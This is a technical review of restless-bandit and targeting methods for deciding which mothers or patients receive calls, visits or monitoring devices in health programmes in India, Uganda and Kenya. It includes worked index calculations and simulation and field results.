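Kilkari serves around 3.2 million women at a time across 18 Indian states and territories, with 72 weekly messages. It has no demographic information about them, so it cannot use SAHELI's method of predicting a new woman's behaviour from registration data. Lalan and colleagues designed a system called CHAHAK that uses each woman's listening history instead. This would be sensible even if no woman's behaviour depended on her history, because the history is the only way to tell the women apart.

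Within six months, the automatic removal rule had removed more than half of the women who enrolled in the state of Odisha in January 2022. CHAHAK can intervene with either an automated call reminding the woman to listen or a home visit from an ASHA, a community health worker in India's public health system.

To estimate the effects of visits and reminder calls, Lalan and colleagues used records from campaigns in Odisha in June 2023. Listening rose by 16 per cent among 148 women who confirmed a visit and by 5 per cent among those who answered 1,519 reminder calls. Women confirmed a visit by ringing a special number, so those who did may have been more willing to listen anyway. The same may be true of women who answered a reminder, so both figures could be too high.

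CHAHAK calculates a separate TARI for each intervention. Let u_i be the predicted time until a woman's listening falls below the threshold if she receives intervention i once, and v the predicted time if she receives nothing. Her index for intervention i is u_i ÷ v. A program then chooses the set of assignments with the highest total index, subject to a budget for each intervention and a limit of one intervention per woman. A quicker method fills each budget from the top of its own list and, if a woman is on both lists, gives her the intervention with the higher index.

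Lalan and colleagues simulated 4,000 women for eight weeks, with 40 visits and 40 reminders a week. The quick method and the exact one both added just under 50 hours of listening compared with doing nothing, while choosing women at random added 31.5 hours. By the last week, both methods had prevented about a third of the dropouts. Because the quick method did practically as well, it is useful for an organisation with little computing power.

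CHAHAK has the same weakness as the original TARI. It adds up ratios instead of weeks gained, so the program can select several small extensions for women about to lapse over larger gains for others. Summing u_i − v would measure the extra weeks directly. The simulation again took the women's responses from a forecasting model trained on all the data, and it did not include a Whittle rule.

### Cognitive models of engagement

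An LSTM learns one set of weights from everyone's data. *Improving the prediction of individual engagement in recommendations using cognitive models* (Seow, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a separate model for each of 210 mothers in ARMMAN's 2022 data. The models are based on *instance-based learning*, a psychological theory that people judge a situation by remembering similar ones.

The model stores each past week as a memory of how much the mother listened, how much she had listened the week before and how long it had been since her last call. To predict next week's listening, it averages the listening across all these memories, with recent weeks and weeks that resemble the present counting for more. Two weights, specific to each mother, set how much the previous week's listening and the time since the last call affect resemblance. Seow and colleagues tried 121 combinations of these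 weights for each mother and kept the one that best predicted her first 25 weeks.

Over the next 14 weeks, the personal models' average error in predicting the following week was 0.23, compared with 0.32 for an LSTM trained on the same mothers. The personal models used only two facts about each situation, while the LSTM used seven weeks of history. This is some evidence that differences between mothers matter, but it isn't conclusive, because the personal models also let each mother's behaviour depend on her past.

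The weights suggested three types of mother. For 62 mothers, listening depended mainly on the time since the last call. For 66, it depended consistently on the previous week's level. The other 82 had low weights for both. Seow and colleagues then trained a separate LSTM for each type on half of the mothers and tested it on the rest. These LSTMs made better predictions than one trained on everyone for 70 of the 105 test mothers, although the average error was about the same.

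Better predictions did not lead to better calls. The table shows the results when TARI used each model's forecasts, with six calls a week.

| Rule | Average share of mothers engaged |
|---|---|
| TARI with an LSTM | 61.1% |
| Rotation | 55.7% |
| TARI with cognitive models | 55.6% |
| Random calls | 54.3% |
| No calls | 46.2% |

Seow and colleagues suspect that the simulator favoured the LSTM, because it used another LSTM to generate the mothers' responses to calls, and one LSTM is likely to predict another well. If they are right, the same bias would have helped TARI in Danassis and colleagues' simulation.

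A second possible reason is that the accuracy test measured only how well each model predicted listening without calls, since none of the 210 mothers received a real call during the 14 test weeks. The ranking also needs the effect of a call. A cognitive model has especially little data for estimating this, because it learns about a mother's response from her own records, which may contain only one call. It also needs 25 weeks of listening data before it can start, and by then many women have already stopped listening.

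### Use in the field

SAHELI kept its two-state model and the Whittle rule. Verma and colleagues report no field use of TARI in their review of the project, which ended in summer 2025. Lalan and colleagues planned to trial CHAHAK in one state before a national launch, but only its method for choosing when to send the recorded messages has since reached the field.

Kilkari makes up to nine attempts to deliver each message, at random times, and still fails to reach about 23 per cent of women. For each woman, CHAHAK treats the seven daily time slots as the arms of an ordinary bandit. It tends to choose slots in which she has often answered, with a bonus for slots it has rarely tried. In simulation, this cut the average number of attempts before a woman answered from 4.9 to 2.5 by the sixth week.

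*Learning to Call* (Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues, 2025) tested a later version in two districts of Odisha. The algorithm pools information between women by assuming that a few common patterns explain most of their preferences. After three weeks of random call times for everyone, the algorithm chose the times for 6,490 women for two weeks, while 6,416 others stayed with random times. The first group answered 46.3 per cent of call attempts and the second group 44.8 per cent. The first group had already been half a percentage point ahead during the random weeks, so the improvement was about one point.

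Pooling seems to have been necessary, because three weeks of one woman's history were too little to learn even which of seven slots suited her best. Dasgupta and colleagues used off-policy evaluation to estimate the result of calling each woman in the slot where she had answered most often in the first three weeks. The estimate was 43.6 per cent, lower than with random times.

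## When engagement is measured on a continuous scale

Under ARMMAN's 30-second cut-off, a woman who listens for 29 seconds counts the same as one who never answers. A call that raises someone's listening time from 29 seconds to 31 therefore counts as a complete success, while one that raises it from 31 seconds to 110 counts as no improvement.

It isn't clear how much of a message the 30-second cut-off represents, because reported message lengths differ. The cut-off is half of the one-minute average that Verma and colleagues give, but about a quarter of the 115 seconds that Behari and colleagues give for the ARMMAN data they used.

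### What the planner sees and what the planner values

The state is the information used to predict a woman's listening, and the reward is what the programme counts as success. The planner chooses them separately, so either can be continuous without the other. TARI, for example, accepts a continuous state, but Danassis and colleagues used a cut-off reward. The simulations of CHAHAK counted hours of listening, although its index kept a cut-off.

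A finer state can be useful even with a cut-off reward, because a woman who heard 90 per cent of last week's message is probably more likely to listen for more than 30 seconds next week than one who heard 26 per cent. A finer reward is much less useful if there are still only two states. Suppose engaged women hear 70 per cent of a message on average and the others 5 per cent, and the planner uses these averages as the rewards. Every Whittle index is then multiplied by 0.65, so nobody's place on the list changes.

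### A model small enough to solve by hand

Let x be the share of this week's message that a woman hears. In an invented model, she will hear ax + b next week without a call and ax + b + c with one. If the reward is x itself, a call made now adds c next week, ac the week after, a²c the week after that, and so on. With discounting, the total is

βc + β²ac + β³a²c + … = βc ÷ (1 − βa).

With a = 0.8, c = 0.1 and β = 0.95, this is 0.095 ÷ 0.24, or 0.40 of a full message. Her current level x does not appear in the formula, and later calls don't affect the result because each adds its own separate amount. The Whittle index is therefore 0.40 for everyone at every level, provided listening stays between 0 and 1. With b = 0.04 it does, since even a woman who hears a whole message and then gets a call is predicted to hear 0.94 of the next one. If a ceiling limited listening, people close to it would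 have a lower index.

This is the two-state formula again, with c as the uplift and a as the persistence. If all women have the same a and c, choosing whom to call at random is as good as any other rule. If they differ, the same women rank first every week, regardless of how much they have been listening. A woman with a = 0.9 and c = 0.08 has an index of 0.52, so she always ranks above the women at 0.40.

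In this version, the women's behaviour is the same, but the reward is 1 when x is at least 0.25 and 0 otherwise. Without calls, everyone's listening drifts towards 0.20 and eventually falls below the cut-off. The table shows how many future weeks each woman spends above it.

| Share heard now | Weeks above cut-off, no call | With one call now | Weeks gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
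| 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 12 | 13 | 1 |

In every row, the call adds the same amount of listening, a total of half a message without discounting. Changing only the reward gives a woman at 0.25 far higher priority for a call than one at 0.10 or 0.60.

The table gives the value of a single call, so it slightly understates the case for calling the woman at 0.10. One call takes her only to 0.22, but a second call a week later would take her to 0.32. Random weekly variation would also smooth out the steps. If next week's listening varied around its prediction with a standard deviation of 0.1, a call would raise the chance of passing the cut-off next week by 36 percentage points for a woman at 0.25, 12 points for one at 0, and almost nothing for one at 0.80.

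A programme should therefore define its reward before making the state more detailed. Some thresholds matter in themselves, such as the 25 per cent threshold in Kilkari's automatic removal rule. The 30-second threshold in mMitra, by contrast, is a judgement about when a message has been heard, and a planner who follows it closely will direct calls to women whose listening times happen to be near it.

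If every extra minute is worth the same, the planner needs to know whether a call does more for women at some listening levels than at others. One way to find out is to regress next week's listening on this week's listening, whether the woman got a call, and the product of the two, preferably using calls made at random. If the coefficient on the product is close to zero, her current level is a poor reason to call her, and the planner should focus on estimating how c and a differ between women. The first half of a message may instead be worth more than the second. The reward then rises steeply and levels off, which favours calling women who hear little, even if a call adds the same amount of listening at every level.

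### Finer bins

The simplest way to handle a continuous state is to divide it into more bins and keep the usual methods. With m bins, each person has 2m(m − 1) transition probabilities, which is 4 for two bins, 40 for five and 144 for nine. Adding history increases the number much further, since nine levels in each of the past three weeks give 729 states and 11,664 probabilities. Extra levels of listening made the Whittle rule do worse in TARI's simulations.

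The planner doesn't have to estimate each probability separately. The linear model above needs only a, b, c and the size of the random variation, and a computer can use these four numbers to fill in a table with any number of bins. The bins are then only a tool for calculation, and the remaining error comes from treating everyone in a bin as if at its midpoint.

Sinha and Mahajan (2025), in *On the sensitivity of restless bandits solutions to uncertainty*, prove a limit on how much this error can cost. Let ε be the largest error in the reward and δ the largest error in the predicted next state, each added up over all arms. When a planner applies the Whittle indices of the binned model to the real one, the extra loss is at most

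(4ε + 3βδL + βδL′) ÷ (1 − β).

Here L is the most that the value function in the binned model can change per unit of change in the state under the best policy, and L′ is the same quantity under the Whittle rule. The binned model must be indexable, but the continuous one need not be.

They apply the limit to machines that wear out. A machine's state runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (fully worn). A repair resets it to 0, and without one it moves to a random point between its present state and 1. With two machines, one repairer and 100 bins, the extra loss is at most 1.04, or 18 to 21 per cent of the total value. With 100 machines and 40 repairers, the limit is 20 to 22 per cent.

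These figures are worst cases, and the true loss is probably far smaller. Another of their examples, with two arms of three states each and slightly wrong probabilities, is small enough to solve exactly. The extra loss was 0.02, while the limit was 1.16. Using more bins also helps, because ε and δ shrink in proportion to bin width. The fast algorithms described earlier compute the indices of a 1,000-state arm in a fraction of a second, and 1,000 bins would reduce the two-machine limit to about 2 per cent if L and L′ stayed the same. But L′ may change, because the value of an index rule can change abruptly where the rule switches from one machine to the other.

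The result also assumes that the reward is continuous in the state, which a cut-off reward is not. The rewards of the two bins on either side of the cut-off differ by a full point however narrow the bins are, so the steepness grows as fast as δ shrinks, and the limit above would never become small. Binning may still work well with a cut-off, but the planner would have to check by simulation, for instance by doubling the number of bins and seeing whether the list of calls changes.

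### Exact indices on an interval

For some models, mathematicians can find the index on the whole interval without bins. The difficulty is that there is now one Bellman equation for every point between 0 and 1, so the unknown is a curve instead of a list of numbers. Niño-Mora (2026), in *Threshold-indexability of restless bandits with real interval state spaces*, makes this manageable by looking only at threshold policies, here those that intervene above some level z. (For a programme that favours low listeners, one reverses the scale.)

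Here the Whittle index of a level x is expressed as a *critical price*, which is a charge for intervening rather than a subsidy for waiting. An arm is *threshold-indexable* if it meets two conditions, neither of which implies the other: every level has exactly one critical price, and at every price some threshold policy is optimal.

The test extends the partial conservation laws described earlier, which compare the marginal reward and marginal work of intervening now. For a person at level x, these are f_x(z) and g_x(z) when the planner will follow threshold z from the next period on. Their ratio when the threshold equals the person's own level is m(x) = f_x(x) ÷ g_x(x). The test has three conditions.

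1. The marginal work g_x(z) is positive for every level and threshold, apart from certain exceptional levels.
2. The ratio m(x) never falls as x rises, and it has no jumps.
3. Raising the threshold slightly past z loses m(z) of reward for each intervention saved. A matching identity holds for a single decision: f_x(z) − m(z) × g_x(z) equals the integral of g_x(y) dm(y) from z to x.

Because g is positive and m never falls, the left-hand side of the single-decision identity is positive exactly when m(x) is greater than m(z). If the price of an intervention is m(z), intervening is therefore worthwhile only for people whose m is above that price, so m is the Whittle index. *A verification theorem for threshold-indexability of real-state discounted restless bandits* (Niño-Mora, 2019) had shown that conditions of this kind are sufficient for threshold-indexability when the future is discounted.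 The 2026 paper also covers long-run averages. It proves that when the first condition and the single-decision identity hold, an arm is threshold-indexable if and only if the second condition also holds.

The linear listening model satisfies the conditions. Each call adds 0.40 regardless of what the planner does later, so f is 0.40 times g at every threshold. This makes m constant, which the second condition allows.

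With the cut-off reward, the best policy in the same model is not always a threshold policy. For example, when four engaged weeks are deducted for each call and β = 0.95, the best policy calls women near the cut-off but not women at 0 or 1. The arm may still be indexable, but the planner would have to establish this another way, such as by testing a binned version.

So far, the exact results cover engineering problems with a natural order. Niño-Mora recovers the known long-run indices for choosing which web pages to crawl and when to transmit over a noisy channel. A third case is the Kalman-filter bandit, where a few sensors track many moving objects and the state is the planner's uncertainty about an object's position. Dance and Silander completed the proof for discounted rewards, but for long-run averages, part of it still depends on conjectures about the exceptional levels, where the marginal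 work is zero.

*Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems* (2017) computes the index as a ratio of two infinite sums, cutting them off after enough terms. With β = 0.95, keeping the error to about 0.001 requires roughly 135 terms. The method's weak point is rounding, because if the calculated state falls almost exactly on the threshold, a tiny error can reverse a decision and change both sums considerably.

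### A pretrained policy for one continuous state

A third approach trains a neural network to choose actions directly, without computing an index. Zhao, Behari and colleagues (2023) call their version PreFeRMAB in *Towards a Pretrained Model for Restless Bandits via Multi-arm Generalization*. The same network is used for everyone. It takes a person's state, a list of facts about them and a penalty for intervening, and produces a probability for each action. A second network estimates future rewards during training, and a third sets the penalty from the states and facts of everyone enrolled. Training uses a simulator in which people join and leave. In use, the planner intervenes on the people with the highest probabilities until the budget runs out.

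Because the network learns from many kinds of people, it can handle new people without further training. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, its shortfall on new people shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of people seen in training. They also found that adapting the trained network to a new group took a fraction of the data needed to train an earlier method from scratch.

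For continuous states, the system adds a step called StateShaping. It estimates the reward at each engagement level and adjusts the scale so that the reward is a linear function of the level. For instance, if the reward stops rising at 0.5, every level from 0.5 to 1 becomes 1.

They tested this on 21 simulated people with a budget of seven interventions per period. Each person's state lay between 0 and 1. It fell by an average of 0.1 to 0.5 per period without an intervention and rose by 0.1 to 0.5 with one, plus random variation. The table shows the average reward per person for two reward functions of the state s.

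| Policy | Reward min(2s, 1) | Reward min(e^s − 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No interventions | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| Random | 4.18 | 3.40 |
| PreFeRMAB without StateShaping | 4.50 | 3.80 |
| PreFeRMAB with StateShaping | 5.28 | 4.38 |

The full system's gain over no intervention was about 35 per cent larger than that of random choice. In a simulated epidemic, where each arm was a region and its state was the share of its population that was uninfected, the version tested gained roughly 40 to 60 per cent more than random choice.

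These results are weak grounds for using the network in a programme like mMitra. The continuous tests compared it only with random choice and doing nothing, so they don't show that it beats a Whittle rule with a few bins. The network also received the true parameters of each simulated person's behaviour, which no real programme has. The test modelled on ARMMAN, with 25 people and seven calls per period, used three discrete states, so it provides no evidence about continuous listening.

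StateShaping has a more basic problem with cut-offs. If the reward is 1 above 0.25 and 0 below, the reshaped state has only two values. The network then loses the information that a continuous state was meant to add, such as the difference between a woman who has just passed the cut-off and one who hears everything.

### Monitors for mothers after birth

Sometimes one number is not enough to describe a person. At Mbarara Regional Referral Hospital in Uganda, which handles about 9,000 deliveries a year, clinicians have been piloting wireless devices that track a mother's vital signs after birth and send an alert to a clinician's phone if the readings leave the normal range. *Optimizing Vital Sign Monitoring in Resource-Constrained Maternal Care* (Boehmer, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is about how to decide who wears the devices when there aren't enough for every mother.

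The state consists of heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen, and how much each has varied over the last five hours. Dividing each of these six numbers into ten bins would give a million states and about two trillion transition probabilities. The interval theory also doesn't apply, because states made of six numbers have no single order from low to high.

The reward combines a cut-off with a continuous scale. A heart rate of up to 120 carries no penalty. Above that, the penalty is e^((h − 120) ÷ 17), where h is the heart rate, so it jumps to about 1 just above 120, then rises to 2.7 at 137 and 7.4 at 154. The other vital signs have similar penalties. A mother slightly outside the normal range therefore lowers the reward, but one in serious danger lowers it much more.

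The hospital's rules also limit the choices. Every mother wears a device for a minimum time, such as the first two hours, and for at most 24 hours. Once staff remove it, she can't easily get it back. In practice, the only decision is who must give up a device when a new mother arrives. PreFeRMAB cannot handle these rules, and it needs facts about each person that the hospital's system is designed not to use.

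Boehmer and colleagues instead trained a small network with *proximal policy optimisation*, a standard method that improves a policy in limited steps by trying it out in a simulator. The same network scores every mother from her vital signs alone. When a device is needed, the mother with the lowest score among those past the minimum time with a device loses hers.

The simulator assumes that a device helps only through its alerts. When a vital sign is abnormal, a clinician responds 70 per cent of the time. The response lowers a high heart rate by about 15 beats a minute and corrects the other signs similarly. The 70 per cent response rate is based on a study at Mbarara, but the size of the benefit is an assumption.

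Most of the tests used simulated patients based on two sets of intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston. The table shows the gain per patient compared with using no devices, when three devices were available and about 20 patients were present. One of the simple rules takes the device from the patient with the least abnormal vital signs.

| Records behind the simulator | Learned policy | Random choice | Least abnormal patient loses device |
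|---|---|---|---|
| First set (MIMIC-III) | 5.44 | 1.02 | 0.71 |
| Second set (MIMIC-IV) | 5.73 | 2.10 | 1.86 |

The learned policy gained 433 per cent more than random choice in the first set and 173 per cent more in the second, although each average has a standard error of about 1.1. The obvious clinical rule did no better than random choice. The learned policy tended to take devices from patients whose vital signs were steady and in a middle range, so it seems to have used the variability of the vital signs as well as their current values.

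The advantage was much smaller in a simulator built from 100 women at Mbarara who had given birth by caesarean. The learned policy still clearly beat random choice, but it beat the least-abnormal rule by 29 per cent with three devices and about 20 patients, and by 20 per cent with seven devices and about 40 patients. Neither difference was statistically significant. Boehmer and colleagues expect the gap to grow with more data, because a simulator fitted to 100 patients produces simple patterns that a simple rule can handle well. The simple rule may also suit these mothers better than it suits intensive-care patients.

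This policy has not been used to assign or remove any real mother's device. Boehmer and colleagues planned to collect more records, check the policy for bias and obtain ethical approval before a first trial at Mbarara and then a randomised trial in several hospitals. Later work on the same problem, *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trains language-model agents to make and explain allocations, but it also uses simulated mothers.

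## Simpler rules and the case of one call per person

Because responses to calls are so hard to estimate, a planner may prefer a simpler rule that needs less information. The full model is worth the extra effort only if it selects different women to call than the simpler rule would, and those women benefit more from the calls.

### Four rivals

| Rule | Who gets the first call | What the planner must know |
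|---|---|---|
| Rotation (round-robin) | The woman who has waited longest | Who has already had a call |
| Risk | The woman least likely to listen next week without a call | How women listen without calls |
| Myopic | The woman with the largest uplift | Her chances of listening next week with and without a call |
| One-call effect | The woman who gains most in the long run from a single call | Her uplift, and her persistence without calls |

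Rotation needs no predictions, so a bad estimate can't affect it. Of the other rules, only the risk rule can be used without evidence about how women respond to calls.

The one-call effect is the discounted listening that a woman gains if she gets a call now and never gets another. Her uplift Δ_s fades at a rate set by her persistence without calls, ρ0, so the total is

βΔ_s ÷ (1 − βρ0).

The next table applies the rules to mothers A and B from the earlier comparison, with β = 0.95, and to a third invented mother, C. C's phone belongs to a relative who is always out. When she is not engaged, her chance of listening next week is 0.02 without a call and 0.03 with one. When she is engaged, it is 0.30 either way.

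| | Risk | Uplift | One-call effect | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, not engaged | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| A, engaged | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| B, not engaged | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| B, engaged | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| C, not engaged | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The risk rule ranks C first, although calling C achieves almost nothing. The myopic rule avoids this mistake but ranks B ahead of A. The same short-sightedness made it perform worse than rotation in the treatment-adherence simulations. The one-call effect and the Whittle index rank these five cases in the same order, so the full model adds nothing to the simpler calculation here.

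### Risk against benefit in field data

Field data can show whether people at high risk also benefit most. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied more than 53,000 community college students in New York. A random subset received texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. In 2017, 37 per cent of students applied by the deadline without reminders, and the reminders raised that share by 6.4 percentage points. Because the reminders were assigned at random, the researchers could estimate the results of other rules for choosing whom to remind, using the students whose actual assignment matched each rule. The table shows how much of the full benefit each rule would have kept if only half the students could get reminders.

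| Who gets the reminders | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to apply without one | Less than a third |
| Students chosen at random | Half |
| Students with the largest estimated effect | 68% |
| Students with the largest effect, estimated from their chance of applying without a reminder | About 75% |

Targeting students by risk did worse than choosing them at random. A text message seems to do little for a student who is far from applying, and some of these students had already left college. Even calling the students *most* likely to apply would have worked well.

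The most successful rule used a simple model in which a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same factor. If the factor is 1.3, a student's chance of applying rises from 5 to 6.4 per cent, from 50 to 56.5 per cent, or from 90 to 92.1 per cent, so students with a chance near 50 per cent gain most. There is plenty of control-group data on who applies without a reminder, and only the factor has to be estimated by comparing the two groups. The more flexible method estimated a separate effect for each kind of student, and its estimates were noisy. A programme with few recorded calls could use the simpler approach, at least for predicting next week's listening.

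Athey and colleagues cite an earlier study by Eva Ascarza, in which a company trying to retain customers did considerably worse by targeting those most likely to leave than by targeting those most likely to respond. Calling people at high risk can still be worthwhile. In *Target the Ego or Target the Group*, a telecommunications company chose a random subset of its likely leavers for a phone call, which cut the share who left by 1.9 percentage points from 17.2 per cent. The experiment compared only likely leavers, so it does not show whether calling other customers would have been better.

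Results from other programmes are more mixed. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) reanalysed five randomised trials of grants to very poor families in India, job training, smaller school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, people at higher risk tended to benefit more, although the estimates were very uncertain. Targeting people by risk tended to work better than choosing them at random, but never by a statistically clear margin. Targeting by estimated effect was clearly better than targeting by risk only in the trial of class sizes. In most of the others, the researchers could not predict from the available data who would benefit.

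The effect rule beat risk targeting in all five trials once it was given part of each person's actual outcome, to imitate a much better predictor. This probably exaggerates what better data could achieve, because outcomes depend partly on luck, which no model could predict.

A planner may also favour people at high risk, even if they gain less, because it values their gains more. Sharma and Wilder found that, where effect targeting worked at all, risk targeting was usually the better choice only if the planner valued a gain to someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as much as the same gain to someone at the 25th. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) similarly found that targeting cash transfers in Kenya only to the most deprived households was unattractive unless the planner's preferences were extremely redistributive.

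Choosing whom to call by risk is reasonable for ARMMAN when it has no usable evidence on how women respond to calls, but it should not keep using this rule once it has such evidence. How well the rule works depends on the intervention. A health worker who can correct a wrong phone number may help a woman who has stopped listening far more than a text message helps a student who has given up on college.

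### One call per woman

Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Listenership* that ARMMAN's deployed system allowed each woman only one service call. ARMMAN discouraged repeated calls to women whose listening had not changed. In the paper's trial, a woman was eligible if she was still receiving the recorded messages, had answered at least one in the previous four weeks and had never had a service call. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* that, with 200,000 women enrolled at any one time and 1,000 calls a week, a second call for one woman means no call for another.

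The standard Whittle index assumes that the planner can call the same woman again. This makes no difference for A and B when they are not engaged, because that is when a call helps them most. At a subsidy equal to the index in that state, no later call would be worth making, so the index equals the one-call effect.

The one-call effect and the index differ in the state with the smaller uplift. When B is engaged, her one-call effect is 0.285 ÷ 0.81 = 0.35, but her index is 0.285 ÷ 0.9525 = 0.30. As with Meena earlier, the index is lower because the planner could call her again if she lapsed. The error is reversed for a woman who responds better when engaged. Her index when not engaged is higher than her one-call effect because later calls can help keep her listening.

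### Call now or wait

If each woman can have only one call, the planner has to decide when to call as well as whom to call. Ranking women by the one-call effect is a natural alternative to using the index, but it doesn't address the timing.

Suppose B is engaged and another invented mother, D, is not. D's chance of being engaged next week is 0.10 without a call and 0.27 with one. If she were already engaged, those chances would be 0.65 and 0.70. D's one-call effect and Whittle index are both 0.34. The one-call rule picks B, whose one-call effect is 0.35, but the Whittle rule picks D because B's index is lower than D's.

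If neither woman can be called later, B is the right choice. If calls will be available later, the planner should call D now and save B's call until the first week she is not engaged. B's call will then gain 0.53, or 0.48 on average after discounting for the wait. The two calls gain 0.82 in total, compared with 0.67 if the planner calls B first and D waits. The Whittle rule gives the better answer here even though its assumption about repeated calls is false.

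A benefits even more from waiting. Calling her while she is engaged gains 0.14, but saving the call until she lapses gains 0.56. An end date can make it better to call now. If B is engaged and has two weeks left, including the current one, a call now gains 0.285 and a call next week gains nothing.

The one-call effect is the right score when the alternative to calling a woman now is never calling her. Most women whom ARMMAN passes over in a given week will never get a call, but those just below the cut-off may well get one soon, so the timing matters for them.

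### An index for a single call

Xiong and colleagues build the one-call limit into the model by giving every state a copy, called a *dummy state*. A woman who receives a call moves into the dummy states and never leaves them. Her state then changes from week to week as it would without calls, and further calls have no effect. The dummy states are like permanent versions of SAHELI's sleeping states, and adding them only doubles the number of states.

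As in mean-field planning, a linear program then plans the whole programme week by week. For every type of woman, state and week, its solution gives the share χ(s, t) of women who should get a call. The share is zero when it is better to wait. The *single-pull index* is

χ(s, t) × r(s, 1),

where r(s, 1) is the reward for the week in which a woman in state s gets her call. The planner works down the list and may leave some calls unused, because calling everyone as soon as possible can waste their only call.

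mMitra could not use the formula without changing it. Under ARMMAN's reward, a woman who is not engaged contributes 0 this week, so her index would be 0 however much a call would help her. Ranking by χ alone would avoid this, but many women could then be tied.

The table compares the rules' results in three of the simulations, each given as a percentage of an upper limit on what any policy could achieve. The first simulation models people using a breathing device for sleep apnoea. The other two model greedy and reliable patients, adapted from the example by Ghosh and colleagues.

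| Rule | Sleep apnoea: 200 people, 10 interventions per period | Greedy and reliable: 1,000 people, 25 per period | Greedy and reliable: 40 people, 1 per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pull index | 99% | 99% | 84% |
| Whittle with copies | 99% | 91% | 84% |
| Whittle with copies and an end date | 77% | 97% | 88% |
| Mean-field planning without the one-call limit | 94% | 93% | 82% |
| Standard Whittle | 89% | 82% | 73% |
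| Random | 70% | 11% | 11% |

Adding the copies to the Whittle calculation recovered much of the loss in most cases, but neither version of the Whittle rule was reliable across all three. The single-pull index was reliable except in the smallest population, where every rule fell well short of the limit. In another sleep apnoea example, with three states instead of five, the standard Whittle rule reached only 46 per cent of the limit. In all of these tests, the rules used the correct probabilities.

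Xiong and colleagues also prove that the loss per person shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of people of each type. As with mean-field planning, the guarantee is too loose for a programme with so few calls. For 20 groups of 10,000 women over 20 weeks, the loss could be as high as about 0.2 engaged weeks per woman, or 40,000 engaged weeks in total. ARMMAN could make only 20,000 calls in that time.

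### Improving on a pilot

The one-call effect still has to be calculated from estimated transition probabilities. Baek, Boutilier and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization for Personalized Interventions in Behavioral Health*, estimate the long-run benefit of a call directly from a pilot programme's records. They call their method DecompPI, short for "decomposed policy iteration".

Policy iteration is a standard way to solve a Markov decision process. The planner starts with any policy and works out the long-run value of each action, assuming the old policy will apply from the next period on. Choosing the best action in every state gives a better policy, and repeating the process eventually gives an optimal one. DecompPI does one round of this, separately for each patient.

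1. Run a pilot under some simple rule, and record each patient's state, calls and later behaviour.
2. Use the records to predict a patient's total future reward under the pilot's rule, first for patients in state s who get a call today, q(s, 1), and then for those who do not, q(s, 0).
3. Compute the *intervention value* z(s) = q(s, 1) − q(s, 0). Each day, call the K patients with the highest values, leaving out anyone whose value is not positive.

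The second step is an ordinary prediction problem, so the state can include any number of facts about a patient. Baek and colleagues stop after one round because a second would need the long-run values of the new rule, which nobody has tried yet. Estimating those values from the pilot would bring back the difficulties of off-policy evaluation.

Treating patients separately avoids the enormous joint state, but it loses the usual guarantee that the new rule will improve on the pilot's. Each patient's value leaves out what is happening to the others, and Baek and colleagues show that the new rule can do worse than the pilot's. They prove that it cannot do worse if the pilot called each patient independently with the same probability γ and the new budget covers at least a share γ of patients.

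They get a stronger result for a two-state model in which a call helps only patients in the bad state. Let p be the chance of recovering without a call, g the chance of lapsing and τ the uplift. If the pilot made very few calls and the future is long, the intervention value is

τ ÷ (p + g).

Since p + g is one minus the patient's persistence, this is the one-call effect without discounting. In this model the bad state always has the larger uplift, so the value also matches the undiscounted Whittle index. That explains why the two rules performed almost identically in the two-state simulations.

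The new rule's gain over making no calls is at least

1 ÷ (2 × (1 + γM))

of the best possible gain, where M is the largest value of τ(1 − p − g) ÷ ((p + g)(1 − p)) among the patients. The guarantee approaches one half as the pilot's calls become rarer. For a population like A, ignoring the small effect of calls when she is engaged, M is 0.875, and a pilot that called 3 per cent of disengaged women each week would guarantee 49 per cent of the best gain.

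This is more useful than a guarantee about total reward, because a planner could reach half of the best total by doing nothing if patients would do fairly well without calls. A weaker version of the guarantee still holds when the estimated values contain errors. If each estimate is within 20 per cent of the true value, the guarantee is multiplied by 0.8 ÷ 1.2, which leaves about a third of the best gain. But every estimate must be accurate in proportion to the true value, which is hard when many true values are close to zero.

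### The tuberculosis study

Keheala, a phone service in Kenya, supports people through the six-month treatment for tuberculosis. Patients confirm by phone each day that they have taken their medicine. Those who don't confirm for two days go on a list for a supporter to call. The supporter is usually someone from the community who knows the treatment first-hand. On an average day during a large trial between 2018 and 2020, 608 patients were enrolled, 210 were on the list and the supporters called about 26. The order of the list was close to random, which made the trial a suitable pilot.

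Baek and colleagues used records of 3,594 patients, described by 34 facts such as age, recent confirmations and earlier calls. They trained the calling rules on half the patients and built a simulator from the other half. Under every rule, only patients who had missed two days were eligible for a call.

Without calls, simulated patients confirmed on 54.2 per cent of days. Keheala's existing rule raised this to 62.0 per cent with 26 calls a day. DecompPI reached 62.2 per cent with 12 calls a day and about 65 per cent with 26. A bandit that aimed only to increase the next day's confirmations needed 23 calls a day to match the existing rule, even though it kept learning from new data and DecompPI did not. A Whittle rule with indices learned from the same records also did worse than DecompPI, even when DecompPI was restricted to the Whittle rule's 45 states.

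The rules chose very different patients.

| Rule, with 26 calls a day | Average effect of a call on confirming the next day | Chance of confirming without a call | Days of treatment left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 8.8 points | 18.2% | 68 |
| DecompPI | 10.6 points | 22.2% | 109 |
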